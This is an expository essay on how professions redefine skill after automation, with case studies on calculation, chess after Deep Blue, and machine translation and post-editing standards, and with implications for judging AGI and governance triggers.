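# How communities redefine skill after automation, and how this affects judgments about AGI

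## Skill, professional territory and artificial general intelligence

When a machine learns to do something that people respect a group of experts for, the experts often revise their account of the skill. Sometimes the new account corrects a mistaken idea of the work that the machine exposed, and sometimes it mainly protects the experts' standing. These revisions shape judgments about artificial intelligence (AI), because people decide how capable a machine is by comparing it with a description of what skilled humans do. The pattern is older than the electronic computer, and arithmetic is an early and well-documented case.

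For most of the history of writing, schools taught calculation alongside reading and writing as a basic art of literate people. The historian Lorraine Daston's lecture *Calculation and the Division of Labor, 1750-1950* (2017) traces its fall from an intellectual activity to a mechanical one between about 1800 and 1970. Early in that period, people took a child's feats of mental arithmetic as a sign of mathematical genius, and told such stories about Euler, Gauss and Ampère. By the late nineteenth century, psychologists and mathematicians were insisting that great mathematicians were rarely lightning calculators, and that lightning calculators were even more rarely great mathematicians. Books about calculating machines featured this argument prominently, and lightning calculators now appeared in vaudeville. In the 1890s Alfred Binet, the French pioneer of intelligence testing, studied two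 of them at length and matched one against four cashiers from the Bon Marché department store. The prodigy beat all four on problems with many digits but lost to the best cashier at multiplying small numbers. Binet concluded that these people were remarkable for their memory and power of attention.

Calculation had begun to look mindless before any calculating machine worked well, so machines alone do not explain why the skill lost its standing. In 1791 the French engineer Gaspard de Prony began a project to compute some 200,000 logarithms. He had a few mathematicians at the top, seven or eight algebraists who broke the formulas down into sums, and seventy or eighty workers who knew only elementary arithmetic and did the adding and subtracting by hand. Prony noticed that the sheets with the fewest errors came from the workers of "most limited intelligence". Charles Babbage, the English designer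 of calculating engines, took this as proof that a machine could do their job.

The new account of arithmetic was also partly true. Speed at sums and talent for mathematics do not always go together, and Binet had evidence of this from calculating prodigies. But the claim that calculating took no mental effort was false for the people who still did it. A psychological study of 1931 found that operators of one calculating machine went through sixteen steps for each calculation and could not sustain the necessary attention for long without rest. The head of accounting at a French railway, who was eager for every saving, thought punch-card operators could work at most six and a half hours a day, for no more than fourteen days in a row each month.

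So a single change of standard (the level or kind of performance that someone requires before granting that a person or machine has a skill) was partly a correction and partly an error. How to tell the two apart is the central question here, and it has consequences outside the trades concerned. People may miss an important change if they raise the standard every time a machine meets it, or credit a machine with work it cannot do if they lower the standard.

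### Three senses of skill

The sociologist Paul Attewell (1990), in *What is skill?*, distinguished four traditions that define skill differently. Positivists treat it as a quantity that a researcher can measure in a person or a job. Ethnomethodologists, who study how people manage everyday life, find that even crossing a road or holding a conversation takes intricate coordination, so a task may look unskilled only because everyone has mastered it. Followers of Max Weber look at how an occupation wins recognition and pay, for instance by limiting entry or requiring long training. Marxists ask how much control workers keep over their own labour. Attewell thought that some long-running disputes in industrial sociology persisted because the two sides meant different things by skill without noticing. Green (2011), in *What is Skill*, still found researchers re-inventing definitions before each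 new analysis, and proposed a functional concept that the disciplines could share.

Distinguishing three senses of skill is enough to follow what happens after automation: what a person can do, what a job demands, and what a community honours and pays for. The positivist tradition mostly measures the first two, while the Weberian tradition deals with the third. Spenner (1990), in *Skill*, reported an emerging consensus that a job's demands have two dimensions, the complexity of the work and the worker's control over it. A job can score high on one and low on the other.

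A description of a job's tasks also does not determine whether people will count the job as skilled. Horrell, Rubery and Burchell (1990), in *Gender and Skills*, asked British workers about their jobs and found that women working part-time were much less likely than men to regard their jobs as skilled, even where both described similar job content. These are self-reports, and they don't show how much of the gap comes from how employers and colleagues rank part-time work.

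These distinctions make the arithmetic case seem less puzzling. A prodigy of 1900 could multiply mentally as well as a prodigy of 1800. The jobs had changed but still demanded intense concentration, while the honour given to the skill had collapsed. The same distinctions help clarify the common claim that a machine lacks real skill. The speaker may mean that the machine fails at something people can do, or that it performs one task but cannot do the whole job. Both claims can be tested. But the speaker may also mean that a machine's performance does not deserve the respect that a person's does, and no test of the machine will settle that.

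### Deskilling and the new work that follows it

Harry Braverman's *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974) is the classic statement of the view that automation reduces the skill in work. *The Deskilling Controversy* (Attewell, 1987) summarises its thesis as the claim that capitalism went on degrading work throughout the twentieth century and so created an ever less skilled working class. In Braverman's account, managers do this by separating planning from doing. They study a craft, divide it into simple steps, give the steps to lower-paid workers and keep the knowledge of the whole for themselves. Babbage had already recommended this arrangement to employers, arguing that they wasted money whenever they paid an accomplished mathematician to do the most basic arithmetic.

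Daston describes almost exactly this change at the British *Nautical Almanac*, a set of astronomical tables for navigators, in the 1930s. Under the old system the superintendent told one man, W. F. Doaken, to "Do the Moon Transit", and finished copy arrived four or five months later. Under the new one six or seven people shared the job and followed 100 to 120 sets of instructions. The superintendent, Leslie Comrie, wanted "ordinary junior market labour with calculating machines" in place of highly paid human computers who worked at home. The new recruits were half a dozen unmarried women. These changes fit Braverman's argument, but Daston's account also contains the main objection to it.

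While Doaken's job lost its skill, another job, held by other people, gained some, because somebody had to write the instructions. Comrie estimated that preparing work for the machines and their operators made up 20 or 30 per cent of the whole calculation. This was hard work of a kind that had scarcely existed before, because the best way for a machine to multiply was seldom the way a person had learned at school, and different machines needed different methods. Daston describes this planning work as a rehearsal for operations research and later for computer programming. Comrie's plan to lease punch-card equipment for tables of the Moon cost about £607 in the first year, against £500 by the old methods, although the reorganised office eventually ran at least 20 per cent cheaper.

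It is much harder to establish whether the gains outweigh the losses across a whole economy. Vallas (1990) observed in *The Concept of Skill* that theorists had tended to dismiss the deskilling thesis although the research findings remained equivocal, and that case studies cannot measure changes in the mix of jobs. A study of one office can record that the calculators' work became simpler, but it will miss the programmers another firm hires ten years later. The new work is also not always skilled or well paid. Real Life's *Calculating Instruments* discusses research on crowdsourced labour by Mary Gray and Siddharth Suri, who use the term "paradox of the last mile" for the way automation keeps creating tasks that are themselves hard to automate. Many of these tasks consist of labelling data or handling difficult cases. Evidence that automation creates new work is therefore a weaker reply to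 Braverman than evidence that it creates new skilled work, though people often treat the first as proof of the second.

### Jurisdiction

Deskilling describes what happens to jobs, but it does not explain why some occupations keep their standing after automation while others disappear. *The System of Professions* (1988), by the sociologist Andrew Abbott, gives the most useful account of this. Its central concept is jurisdiction, a profession's accepted claim to be the group that handles a certain kind of problem. Professions compete for jurisdictions, so one profession's gain is usually a neighbouring profession's loss.

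A profession's claim to its territory rests on work that Abbott divides into diagnosis, inference and treatment. A doctor classifies the complaint, reasons about it where the right response is not obvious, and then acts. The profession presses its claim before the law, the public and the workplace, and may win full control, accept a subordinate place, divide the territory with a rival, or keep only the right to advise. The claim is most vulnerable at inference. Where the step from diagnosis to treatment becomes routine, outsiders have less reason to think that only a professional can take it, and a machine that takes it reliably is the plainest evidence that a professional is not needed for that step.

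Abbott thought that abstract knowledge allows professions to respond by changing the description of the problem. Any occupation can obtain a licence, as beauticians do, or adopt a code of ethics, as estate agents do. But *The professions as an object of study* (2008) argues that only a body of knowledge governed by abstractions can "redefine its problems and tasks, defend them from interlopers ...". If a group defines its work as a procedure, it loses the work when someone automates that procedure. Defining the work by the principle that the procedure served lets the group claim that the procedure was never essential. Rival professions can also use abstract knowledge to take over work. One case study in *The System of Professions* follows people's personal problems from the mid-nineteenth century, through the fashionable diagnosis of "American nervousness", to the rise of psychotherapy. It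 ends with the clergy surrendering these problems to psychiatrists, who had offered a new theory of what kind of problem they were.

Abbott's argument fits the history of calculation well, though his book does not use it as a case. *Before computers, there were these humans*, The Christian Science Monitor's review of David Alan Grier's history of the occupation, recounts how human computers, many of them women, did skilled and exhausting work for two centuries. The occupation disappeared quickly in the middle of the twentieth century, once electronic machines were faster and more reliable. Astronomers and mathematicians held the theory behind the sums, so the computers had no broader account of their work to fall back on. Mathematicians could give up arithmetic without loss because they still had the theory.

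Unlike the rivals in Abbott's cases, a machine cannot claim a jurisdiction itself, but the people who build it, sell it or hire cheaper staff to run it can. A profession that argues about what the machine lacks is usually also arguing with these people.

### Boundary work

In *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science*, the sociologist Thomas Gieryn (1983) studied how scientists distinguished science from other activities in speeches and popular writing, whereas philosophers had long tried to find the feature that separates science from everything else. He used the term boundary work for the scientists' practice of attributing selected characteristics to science to set it apart from some other activity. This helped them gain authority and careers, deny these to people they called pseudoscientists, and keep politicians out of their research.

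Gieryn's main example is John Tyndall, a physicist who lectured at the Royal Institution in Victorian London and wanted public money for science at a time when British researchers had few paid posts. Tyndall competed with both the clergy and engineers. The clergy claimed authority over nature, and when the Prince of Wales recovered from typhoid in 1871 after national prayers, clergymen credited the prayers. Tyndall backed a proposal to make one hospital the object of national prayer and compare its death rates before and after, but nobody ran the experiment. Engineers were competitors because many Britons thought self-taught mechanics had made the Industrial Revolution without help from scientists, which left little reason to fund science. Tyndall presented science as empirical and useful when arguing against the clergy, but as theoretical, the pure source of the knowledge mechanics used,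 when arguing against engineers. Gieryn concluded that science "is no single thing" and that its defenders choose the description that works best against their current opponent.

A profession's account of itself can be boundary work and still be true. Tyndall had a stake in the prayer experiment, but he proposed a fair kind of test. The people who said that great mathematicians are rarely lightning calculators also had a stake in their claim, which does not make it false. An interest in a conclusion is a reason to check it. A stronger sign of trouble appears in Gieryn's material, where a profession's description of itself changes with its opponent while the thing described stays the same.

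### The AI effect

AI researchers have complained for half a century that their successes set off a similar reaction. In *CV*, a page of his adages and coinages, the computer scientist Larry Tesler dates one version of the complaint to about 1970: "Intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet." He explains that many people define humanity partly by its supposedly unique intelligence, so whatever a machine or an animal can do must be something else. Pamela McCorduck's history *Machines Who Think* (1979) described how each time somebody got a computer to do something, such as play good checkers, a chorus of critics answered "but that's not thinking". The tendency to stop counting an ability as intelligence once a machine has it is now called the "AI effect", a later name that Tesler credits to others.

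Some of the early sayings are about which problems count as AI, and others are about what counts as intelligence. *As soon as it works, no one calls it AI anymore* (Garson O'Toole, 2024) lists them with their dates. The earliest, from 1971, attributes to the researcher Bertram Raphael the view that AI is a collective name for problems nobody yet knows how to solve properly by computer. On that definition, problems leave the field when they are solved, without anyone belittling them. Something like this happened to programs for symbolic algebra and calculus, which researchers moved out of AI and into the study of algorithms. The best-known version of Tesler's line, "AI is whatever hasn't been done yet", comes from Douglas Hofstadter's *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979) and is also about the label of a field. Tesler's own wording and McCorduck's anecdote contain a stronger charge, that critics change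 their idea of intelligence itself to keep machines out.

McCorduck later wrote that the issue was "the social, not scientific, definition" of thinking, which had troubled a generation of Western intellectuals who took their identity mainly from their intelligence. Primož Krašovec's *The AI effect today* (2025) offers a psychological explanation: people experience their own intelligence as self-awareness, cannot believe that a machine is self-aware, and therefore deny that it is intelligent. Both explanations assume that the critics are wrong. The sayings come mostly from people in or close to the field, who had their own interest in the matter, and experiments are better evidence than complaints. Some critics also never accepted the standard they are accused of moving. The linguist Emily Bender (2026) holds in *Artificial Intelligence* that the term does not refer to a coherent set of technologies,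 and someone with that view can consistently refuse to apply it to each new system.

The opposite mistake, overestimating machines, is about as old. Krašovec contrasts the AI effect with the ELIZA effect, named after a simple 1966 program that imitated a psychotherapist and that users believed had feelings and understanding. Experts overestimated machines too. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, predicted that machines would be able to do "any work a man can do" within twenty years. In Communications of the ACM, Moshe Vardi discussed this forecast alongside the complaints about moving standards.

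### Three judgments that depend on a standard

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine about as capable as people across most kinds of mental work. Definitions differ on which work counts and how well the machine must do it, and these differences cause much of the dispute about whether AGI has arrived.

A shift in standards can distort judgments about whether AGI has arrived, whether a warning sign has occurred, and whether an AI system has met a governance trigger. A warning sign is an event that people said beforehand would show that AI had become dangerous or transformative. A governance trigger is a stated condition that obliges a company or government to act. In each case, someone compares a machine with a description of human ability, so a change in the description can change the verdict.

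A company might promise extra safeguards once its model can do the work of a junior researcher. If the company later decides that this work is really about choosing good problems, a model that writes all the code and runs all the experiments would not trigger the safeguards. If it instead decides that the work was mostly coding, the model would trigger them early, and the company would take precautions against an ability that the model may not have.

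## Chess: an ability stops counting as a sign of intelligence

Chess is an unusually well-documented example of the AI effect, because people wrote down what a machine champion would prove decades before one existed. Someone who believes that championship chess takes thought and that computers cannot think has to give up one of these beliefs when a computer wins. Many commentators decided that chess did not take thought after all. The mathematician Claude Shannon foresaw this choice in 1950, in the first published article on programming a computer to play chess. He wrote that people generally considered thinking necessary for skilled play, so a solution would force us either to admit that mechanized thinking is possible or to narrow our concept of thinking.

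### Chess as a measure of the mind

*Is chess the drosophila of artificial intelligence?* (Ensmenger, 2011) describes how AI researchers made chess, a game long associated with intellect, their standard experiment. In 1965 the Soviet mathematician Alexander Kronrod had to justify spending expensive computer time on correspondence chess. He called the game the drosophila of artificial intelligence, after the fruit fly that geneticists use in experiments. Herbert Simon and William Chase wrote in 1973 that whoever built a successful chess machine would seem to have "penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor".

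Chess also suited researchers for practical reasons. Players already had a notation that a machine could read, a large literature on openings and endings, and a numerical rating for every competitor. Programmers could therefore show measurable progress year after year, which was possible in few other branches of AI. Ensmenger argues that chess became the field's favourite test more because of these customs than because of anything in the structure of the game.

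Some people expected that only a machine with a mind like ours could beat the best chess players. Davis's *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach* quotes Douglas Hofstadter's 1979 guess that no program made only for chess would ever beat everyone. He thought a program that could would have general intelligence, and might refuse a game because it was bored with chess and would rather talk about poetry. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus mocked the chess programs of 1965, one of which had lost to a ten-year-old. AI researchers then arranged a game between Dreyfus and MacHack, a program from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and he lost. They celebrated in print, although he had never claimed to play well and his defeat had no bearing on his wider critique. According to *Blues for Deep Blue* in The Wilson Quarterly, Dreyfus was still relegating formidable chess computers to science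 fiction in his 1992 book *What Computers Still Can't Do*.

In 1957 Simon had made the opposite forecast, that a computer would be world champion within ten years. He and Shannon both hoped that it would play somewhat as people do. A player has on average 38 legal moves at each turn, so no machine can follow every possible continuation of a game. Shannon described one method that searches all lines to a limited depth and another that examines only the promising ones, as a grandmaster does. He preferred the selective method, but the exhaustive one was easier to program. An exhaustive program builds a tree of moves and replies and scores the position at the end of each line, counting perhaps one point for a pawn and five for a rook, with extra points for control of important squares. It then works back through the tree, assuming that each player always chooses their own best move. Researchers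 call this procedure minimax, and it gets stronger as hardware gets faster. By the early 1970s it had replaced almost every other method.

In 1958 Simon and his collaborator Allen Newell had also required that a chess program find good moves for the right reasons, as part of an attempt to simulate human thought. The field abandoned this condition in its pursuit of tournament victories. Some later critics of machine chess were therefore applying a standard set by AI's founders rather than inventing one after losing.

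### Deep Blue and the reactions to it

In February 1996 IBM's computer Deep Blue won the first game of a match against the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Scientific American's *The Deep Blue Team Plots Its Next Move* reports that he came back to win the match 4–2. In May 1997 a newer version, which examined about 200 million positions a second, beat him 3.5–2.5.

Kasparov's descriptions of Deep Blue changed a great deal. In Time's *The Day That I Sensed a New Kind of Intelligence*, he wrote that he had his first glimpse of artificial intelligence in 1996, when the computer offered a pawn in "a wonderful and extremely human move". Cardiff University's *Leave it to the Machines?* (2023) recounts that in the 1997 match, Deep Blue played a move that the grandmaster Yasser Seirawan called "human like", and that Kasparov at first suspected IBM's team of cheating. But in a 2010 essay for The New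 York Review of Books, Kasparov wrote that Deep Blue "was only intelligent the way your programmable alarm clock is intelligent".

In 1979 Hofstadter treated chess as a creative pursuit comparable to music or literature. By 1996 he was telling The New York Times, "I used to think chess required thought." He now realised that a machine could bypass deep thinking in chess, much as an aeroplane flies without flapping its wings, and he ranked chess below music and literature because, in his view, they required a soul. The newspaper's story, reprinted as The Spokesman-Review's *Deep Blue Still Stuck In Shallows*, dates from the week after Kasparov won the 1996 match, although Ensmenger presents the remark as a response to the 1997 defeat. Kasparov's loss of a single game had been enough to change Hofstadter's mind.

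In the same story, technology forecaster Paul Saffo asked what "the new arbitrary measure" would be and suggested the board game Go. Ensmenger reported in 2011 that the best Go programs still played like advanced amateurs. Five years later, Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world.

Many people explained the result with comparisons. The linguist Noam Chomsky likened a computer's success at chess to a bulldozer's at weightlifting. Van Gelder's *Into the Deep Blue Yonder* (1997) recorded another comparison, to a pole-vaulter competing against a helicopter. The philosopher John Searle thought a chess machine no more important than a pocket calculator. Time's *How Hard Is Chess* argued that when a computer plays chess, as when a calculator adds, we should conclude that the task can be done without a mind. These comparisons are weaker than they look,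 because leading AI researchers had chosen chess as a test of thought and nobody had proposed weightlifting as one. Searle is a partial exception, since he had already argued against mechanical thought on other grounds and so was not changing his standard.

IBM also played down its machine. Its representatives said that Kasparov played with insight and imagination while Deep Blue merely cranked out possibilities, and they promoted the same hardware for traffic control and internet services. The philosopher Van Gelder suggested that IBM did this for commercial reasons, to avoid looking like Dr Frankenstein after humiliating mankind.

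### What the victory disproved

Hofstadter was right to change his mind about what winning at chess requires, because he had made a definite prediction and a machine's play had proved it wrong. Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, wrote his review between the two matches. He listed questions that Deep Blue could not answer, such as what checkmate is, or whether a bishop on a black square can ever reach a white one. Chess had turned out to be a poor test of general intelligence, but that does not mean people play without thinking, and Hofstadter still called Kasparov a deep thinker.

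Davis nevertheless held that the 1996 match proved Hofstadter right in a deeper sense. He argued that Kasparov had stepped back from the game, found the machine's weaknesses and exploited them, and that a reasoner who can abstract in this way has creative powers that Deep Blue lacked. He added that the point would stand even if the next program beat such a reasoner at chess, as it did a year later. But if Kasparov's victory was evidence for the value of abstraction, his defeat should be some evidence against it, at least in chess.

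Simon's standard was much looser in 1996 than in 1958, when he and Newell had required a program to choose its moves for the right reasons. He admitted in 1996 that he had expected selective search, not brute force, to bring machines level with people. But he was willing to call what Deep Blue did thinking, because it combined enormous calculation with some ability to recognise and discard useless moves. He said people combine the same two things in a different ratio.

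John McCarthy, a founder of both AI and competitive computer chess, shows that someone can believe in the AI effect and still be unimpressed by Deep Blue. People usually credit him with the complaint that nobody calls a program AI once it works. Yet in 1997 he said computer chess had developed as genetics might have if geneticists had concentrated since 1910 on breeding racing fruit flies, producing some science but mainly very fast flies. *Chess Match (11)* (Battles, 2010) quotes a version of this comparison in which McCarthy blamed competition and commerce for displacing scientific aims. He wanted chess programs to teach researchers something about intelligence, but in Ensmenger's judgement they produced no new theory of the mind or of computation.

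In MIT Technology Review (2007), the philosopher Daniel Dennett disputed the assumption that Kasparov had been doing something entirely different from Deep Blue. As far as anyone knows, he argued, Kasparov's brain is also a massively parallel search engine with excellent ways of ignoring unpromising moves. In Dennett's view, saying that Kasparov used intuition only means that he did not know how his good moves came to him. Deep Blue's designers had done much of its analysis in advance, but generations of players, coaches and books had done the same for Kasparov. Dennett also mocked a New York Times editorial for suggesting that the ability to be intimidated by Deep Blue might make humans unique.

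Dennett's argument undermines the assumption that the brain does something beyond computation, but it doesn't show that human players and chess computers compute in similar ways. Research that Ensmenger cites found that human players rarely look more than one or two moves ahead and rely on recognising patterns. Dennett accepted that the two searches had very different shapes and denied only that this made them "an entirely different means of choosing a move". The remaining disagreement is about how different the methods must be for the difference to matter, which a chess result cannot settle.

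Van Gelder took a middle position, concluding that Deep Blue had real intelligence in one closed, well-defined domain and none elsewhere. He pointed out that no machine could play well by checking every possibility, so Deep Blue depended on rules of thumb that a team including a grandmaster had refined over years. Ensmenger gives less weight to chess knowledge, citing evidence that programs sometimes played better with less of it.

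### What players came to value

Chess became more popular after machines surpassed human players, which suggests that finding the best move was never its only point. Stafford, in *Superhuman intelligence already exists*, reports a boom in recent decades, with more young players, including more girls, and a larger audience for the world championship between humans. He attributes this to interest in particular people and the effort they have made. Matches between humans and machines, however, went out of fashion. In a 2010 essay excerpted in Juul's *Kasparov on Human and Machine Chess* (2010), Kasparov wrote that such matches "held little interest" before 1994 or after 2004, because computers had gone so quickly from too weak to too strong.

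Chess players began training with engines, the programs that choose moves. Hartmann (2008), in *Garry Kasparov Is a Cyborg, or What ChessBase Teaches Us about Technology*, describes how the American master Tim Mirabile prepared to play the grandmaster Igor Novikov in 2002. Mirabile searched a database for Novikov's games as Black and saw that Novikov nearly always chose the same opening. He then replayed one of these games, from 1987, with an engine running. The engine rated a rook move above the one Novikov's opponent had played. Mirabile knew that engines misjudged some positions, so he tried out variations until he trusted the idea. Novikov played into the same line and lost in forty-four moves. Hartmann contrasts this with spectators who pasted engine evaluations into online chat instead of analyzing the games themselves, and with people who let an engine play under their account and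 boasted of its rating.

Human and computer moves also became harder to tell apart. In the 2010 essay, as *Garry Kasparov, chess and computers* (2010) quotes it, Kasparov wrote that the machine does not care about style or centuries of established theory. Strong players nevertheless learned from machines. Magnus Carlsen, then world champion, said in 2019 that AlphaZero had made him a very different player in style. Van Gelder had already noticed in 1997 that engines were becoming more like human players, as they began to set the kind of long-range traps that had once been a human speciality.

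For some years, people working with chess engines seemed to play the best chess. Kasparov tried a form of the game in which each player could consult a computer, and he drew his match 3–3 because the machines cancelled out his advantage in tactical calculation. In 2005 a website held a "freestyle" tournament open to any combination of people and computers. By Kasparov's account, a strong human with a weak laptop could beat the specialised chess computer Hydra, and the winners were two American amateurs who ran three computers at once. He concluded that a good method of working with machines could outweigh playing strength.

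In 2005, when engines and the best humans were about equal, it was reasonable to see human skill as the judgement that completes a machine's calculation. *Computers and chess masters* (Bilalić, Graf and Vaci, 2024) dates the point at which publicly available engines matched the highest human ratings to between 2002 and 2006. The engine Stockfish is now rated about 700 points above Carlsen, which gives it a win probability of roughly 99.9 per cent, so a human partner has few mistakes left to correct. A reasonable account of human skill can therefore become wrong within fifteen years.

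Players have also lost some of the pleasure of the game. In *Our Deep Blue Obsolescence*, published in Persuasion, Sam Kahn remembers that the best part of tournaments in the 1990s and 2000s came after the game, when the two opponents and a crowd of onlookers argued about what should have happened. At a recent tournament, his opponent typed their hard-fought draw into an engine while they queued for a sandwich, and the engine listed their blunders. Kahn also describes how suspicion of hidden computers has soured competitive chess. This is one player's experience, but a rise in playing strength would not measure the pleasures he describes.

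### Playing strength since the arrival of engines

If automation simply caused deskilling, people would get worse at chess once machines played it better, because they would have less reason to cultivate the skill. *Life Cycle Patterns of Cognitive Performance over the Long Run* (Strittmatter, Sunde and Zegners, 2020) provides the longest record for checking this. It compares moves from more than 24,000 professional games played between 1890 and 2014 with those a modern engine would choose. The data cover 1.6 million moves by 20 world champions and 4,274 of their opponents (World Economic Forum, *This study of 1.6 million chess moves found the age we hit*, 2020). The engine was Stockfish 8, and the researchers left out the opening and closing moves that players know by heart (Nautilus, *Scientists Analyzed 24,000 Chess Matches to Understand Cognition*, 2020). Using one engine for every game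 let them measure players from 1900 and 2010 against the same standard.

Chess play improved throughout the twentieth century, and it improved faster in the 1990s, when strong engines reached home computers. Players born after the 1970s scored about 8 per cent higher than those born around the 1870s. Players improved quickly until their early twenties, peaked at about 35 and declined later in life. Strittmatter and colleagues attribute the long-run improvement more to differences between generations, possibly through better training, than to changes that affected players of all ages at once.

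*Better than our predecessors* (2020), a report from Sunde's university, LMU Munich, explains that professionals stop entering tournaments when they are no longer competitive, so the curve probably overstates how well players perform at older ages. The data also describe champions and the people good enough to play them, so they provide little information about ordinary club players.

Bilalić and colleagues only partly confirmed the result. They analysed 11.6 million decisions from games involving the top 20 players, the top 20 juniors and the top 20 players over 65 in each year from 1985 to 2021. The best players improved steadily, with no sudden jump when strong engines arrived, though juniors improved sharply around 1999. By their reading, the share of best moves in Strittmatter and colleagues' data rose by more than 8 per cent from 1995 to 2010, whereas the top players in Bilalić and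 colleagues' data gained only about 2 per cent. They suggest that the gap may arise because the earlier study covered only champions and their opponents. The neural-network engines that followed AlphaZero in the late 2010s had no visible effect on the very best players.

Neither study can prove that engines caused the improvement, since many other things changed over the same decades. Bilalić and colleagues describe two more persuasive comparisons, between players with and without access to engines. West German players, who could use chess computers in the 1980s, improved more than Soviet players, who could not. When strong Go engines became freely available, South Korean professionals doing military service had no access to them and did not improve significantly, while their colleagues outside the military did.

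These findings are strong evidence against the idea that a machine's superiority must wear away human ability. They are a weaker guide to ordinary workplaces, because the rules of chess forbid engines during play. Professionals still have to find every move themselves, so they have strong reason to learn from the machine. No such rule stops an employer from buying the machine's output.

### Playing the person

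Some philosophers argue that playing chess against a person uses skills that playing against an engine does not. A human player can reason about an opponent's fear, confidence or plans, knowing that the opponent is doing the same. In one world championship game, Anatoly Karpov declined a knight that Kasparov had offered. When an interviewer later asked whether Karpov had trusted Kasparov's calculations or his feelings, Kasparov said it was his feelings. Reasoning of this kind is useless against a program. The same philosophers counted the games of twenty active members of one chess website and found that, on average, each had played about 3,660 against people and 41 against computers.

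*Strategy and Sociability* (Fine, 2014) contains a good deal of evidence that chess players try to anticipate each other's thinking, drawn from five years of watching tournaments and clubs and interviewing some fifty players. One strong player told Fine that an opponent would be studying his past games, so he was trying to imagine what the opponent would conclude from them. Others prepared unfamiliar openings for important matches so that their past games would mislead opponents. The grandmaster David Bronstein called live chess "thinking for two". The psychiatrist Karl Menninger, who died in 1990, had already described the game as a "progressive interpenetration of minds", so players did not invent this view as an excuse after Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997.

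Dennett would put much of this outside chess. He compares trying to intimidate an opponent to the covert pushing and shoving in a football match, and says a machine's immunity to intimidation only means that people have to beat it fairly. But predicting an opponent's plans is fair play, and good players have always trained themselves to do it. The argument that such skills matter therefore explains why people still prefer human opponents, and it corrects the view that chess is pure calculation. It gives no reason to discount Deep Blue's win, because the machine won under the ordinary rules without these skills.

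## Translation: a job is divided into machine work and human work

Translators, unlike chess players, have no rule that keeps machines out of their work. A firm that needs a manual in Czech can buy a translation made by a machine, a person or both, and agencies, clients and standards bodies have divided the job along these lines. Machines translate some texts alone, people translate others, and in post-editing a person corrects a machine's output.

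### Who gets which text

*Post-editing* (Olohan, 2021) describes how companies use unedited machine translation for material that is too short-lived or too voluminous to pay a translator for, such as customer reviews and support pages. They usually want a person involved when a text is prominent and their reputation depends on it. In a European Commission survey, most small and medium-sized firms found machine translation useful for understanding websites and for after-sales service. They preferred human translation for marketing, signing contracts, settling commercial disputes and dealing with foreign authorities.

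Whether a job goes to a machine or a person depends more on how much harm a mistake could do than on how hard the text is to translate. A routine contract clause may be easier to translate than an angry review full of slang, yet the clause goes to a person and the review to a machine. Olohan notes that it is legally unsettled who is liable when a machine's error does damage, and that checkers easily miss errors in machine translations because the text is fluent. A firm's preference for a human translator is therefore weak evidence that a machine would have done the work badly.

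Literary translation was already partly separate from business translation before automation. *Academic boundary work and the translation profession* (Koskinen and Dam, 2016) examines how researchers do boundary work, which means arguing over who belongs in a field. It looks at the twelve articles of a journal issue that Koskinen and Dam had edited. All twelve dealt mainly with business translation and tacitly treated it as the professional kind. One, by Rakefet Sela-Sheffy, described an elite of literary translators in Israel who wanted recognition as artists and cared little about professional status. Creative adaptation, which the industry calls transcreation, is also human work. It involves rewriting an advertisement or a game so that it has the same effect on a different audience.

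The twelve articles did not agree on who counts as a professional translator. Some counted only people with training, while others counted anyone who translated for a living. Several treated permanent staff jobs as the ideal, although one article reported that 74 per cent of European translators were freelancers. Koskinen and Dam point out that researchers have an interest in the answer, since many of them train translators and benefit from the idea that training matters. They also admit that they influenced the result by asking contributors to think about centres and peripheries. Still, the lack of an agreed entry requirement helps to explain why translation's jurisdiction, its accepted claim to a kind of problem, was weak, and why translators had little power to stop an agency from reorganising their work.

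### International standards for post-editing

Two standards formalized the division. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published one of them, ISO 17100, in 2015. It covers translation services, and companies can be certified against it. According to Balbo's *Planned Revision of ISO 17100*, it requires a second person to revise every translation. It does not cover raw machine output followed by post-editing.

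Two years later, ISO published a separate standard for post-editing, ISO 18587. It distinguishes light post-editing, which aims only at a comprehensible text, from full post-editing, which aims at "a product comparable to a product obtained by human translation" (ISO, 2017). Its detailed requirements apply only to full post-editing. The introduction states that no machine translation system has output equal to human translation, and that final quality therefore still depends on people.

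Together, these documents distinguish texts by how they were made. A text that met the definition of full post-editing would be as good as a human translation but would still fall outside ISO 17100. Olohan compared the skills that the two standards require and found the lists almost identical, including research skills, cultural knowledge and command of the subject. The requirements for post-editors differ slightly. For instance, their degree need only include significant translation training, and they must be able to judge whether editing a machine's draft is worth the time. Olohan concludes that post-editing is an activity within translation, not a separate practice.

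A late-2019 survey cited by Olohan supports that conclusion. Of the 7,363 language professionals it reached worldwide, 35 per cent offered post-editing as a service, but 55 per cent used machine translation, some of them on projects where the client had not asked for it. Some of the work that clients bought as human translation had therefore begun as a machine draft.

Both standards are now under revision. Balbo lists the open questions for ISO 17100, including whether to admit post-editing and whether a post-editor's check can count as the compulsory revision. Some stakeholders want to merge the two standards. Crossley, in *ISO 18587*, reports that the revisers of the post-editing standard believe the two routes should reach similar quality. They also wanted to replace "machine translation" with "non-human translation", to include large language models, but dropped the idea because a revision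 could not change a standard's title or scope. The draft that the German standards institute, DIN (2026), published in September nevertheless uses the new term in its title. It also has a clause on hybrid processes and annexes on generative AI and automatic quality estimates. DIN took public comments until 11 November 2026.

### Titles, pay and resistance

ISO defines a translator as someone who translates and a post-editor as someone who post-edits, but companies have not used these titles consistently. Sakamoto (2019), in *Why do many translators resist post-editing?*, surveyed the websites of 155 British translation companies in late 2017 and found 37 that appeared to offer post-editing. Eighteen of these assigned the work to "translators" or "linguists", ten named no job title, and nine used other terms, such as "post-editor", "reviewer" or "language experts". Another 39 companies advertised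 against machine translation, for example by promising that people did all their translation.

Pay made the difference between the jobs much clearer. The Financial Times' *How AI has de-skilled translation* (2026) includes an interview with Petr Čermoch, who subtitles television programmes in Czech. One large agency cut its offer from $5 to $1.50 per minute of video when it moved to post-editing. Another translator reported that agencies in her field had roughly halved their rates per word. The lower rates are based on the assumption that correcting is much faster than translating. Mark Rawson, a translator in Taiwan, disputes this because a careful checker has to read the original and the draft together, which he called "two or three times harder than pure translation work". However, Olohan cites a study of translators at the European Commission in which most, but not all, worked faster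 with machine output.

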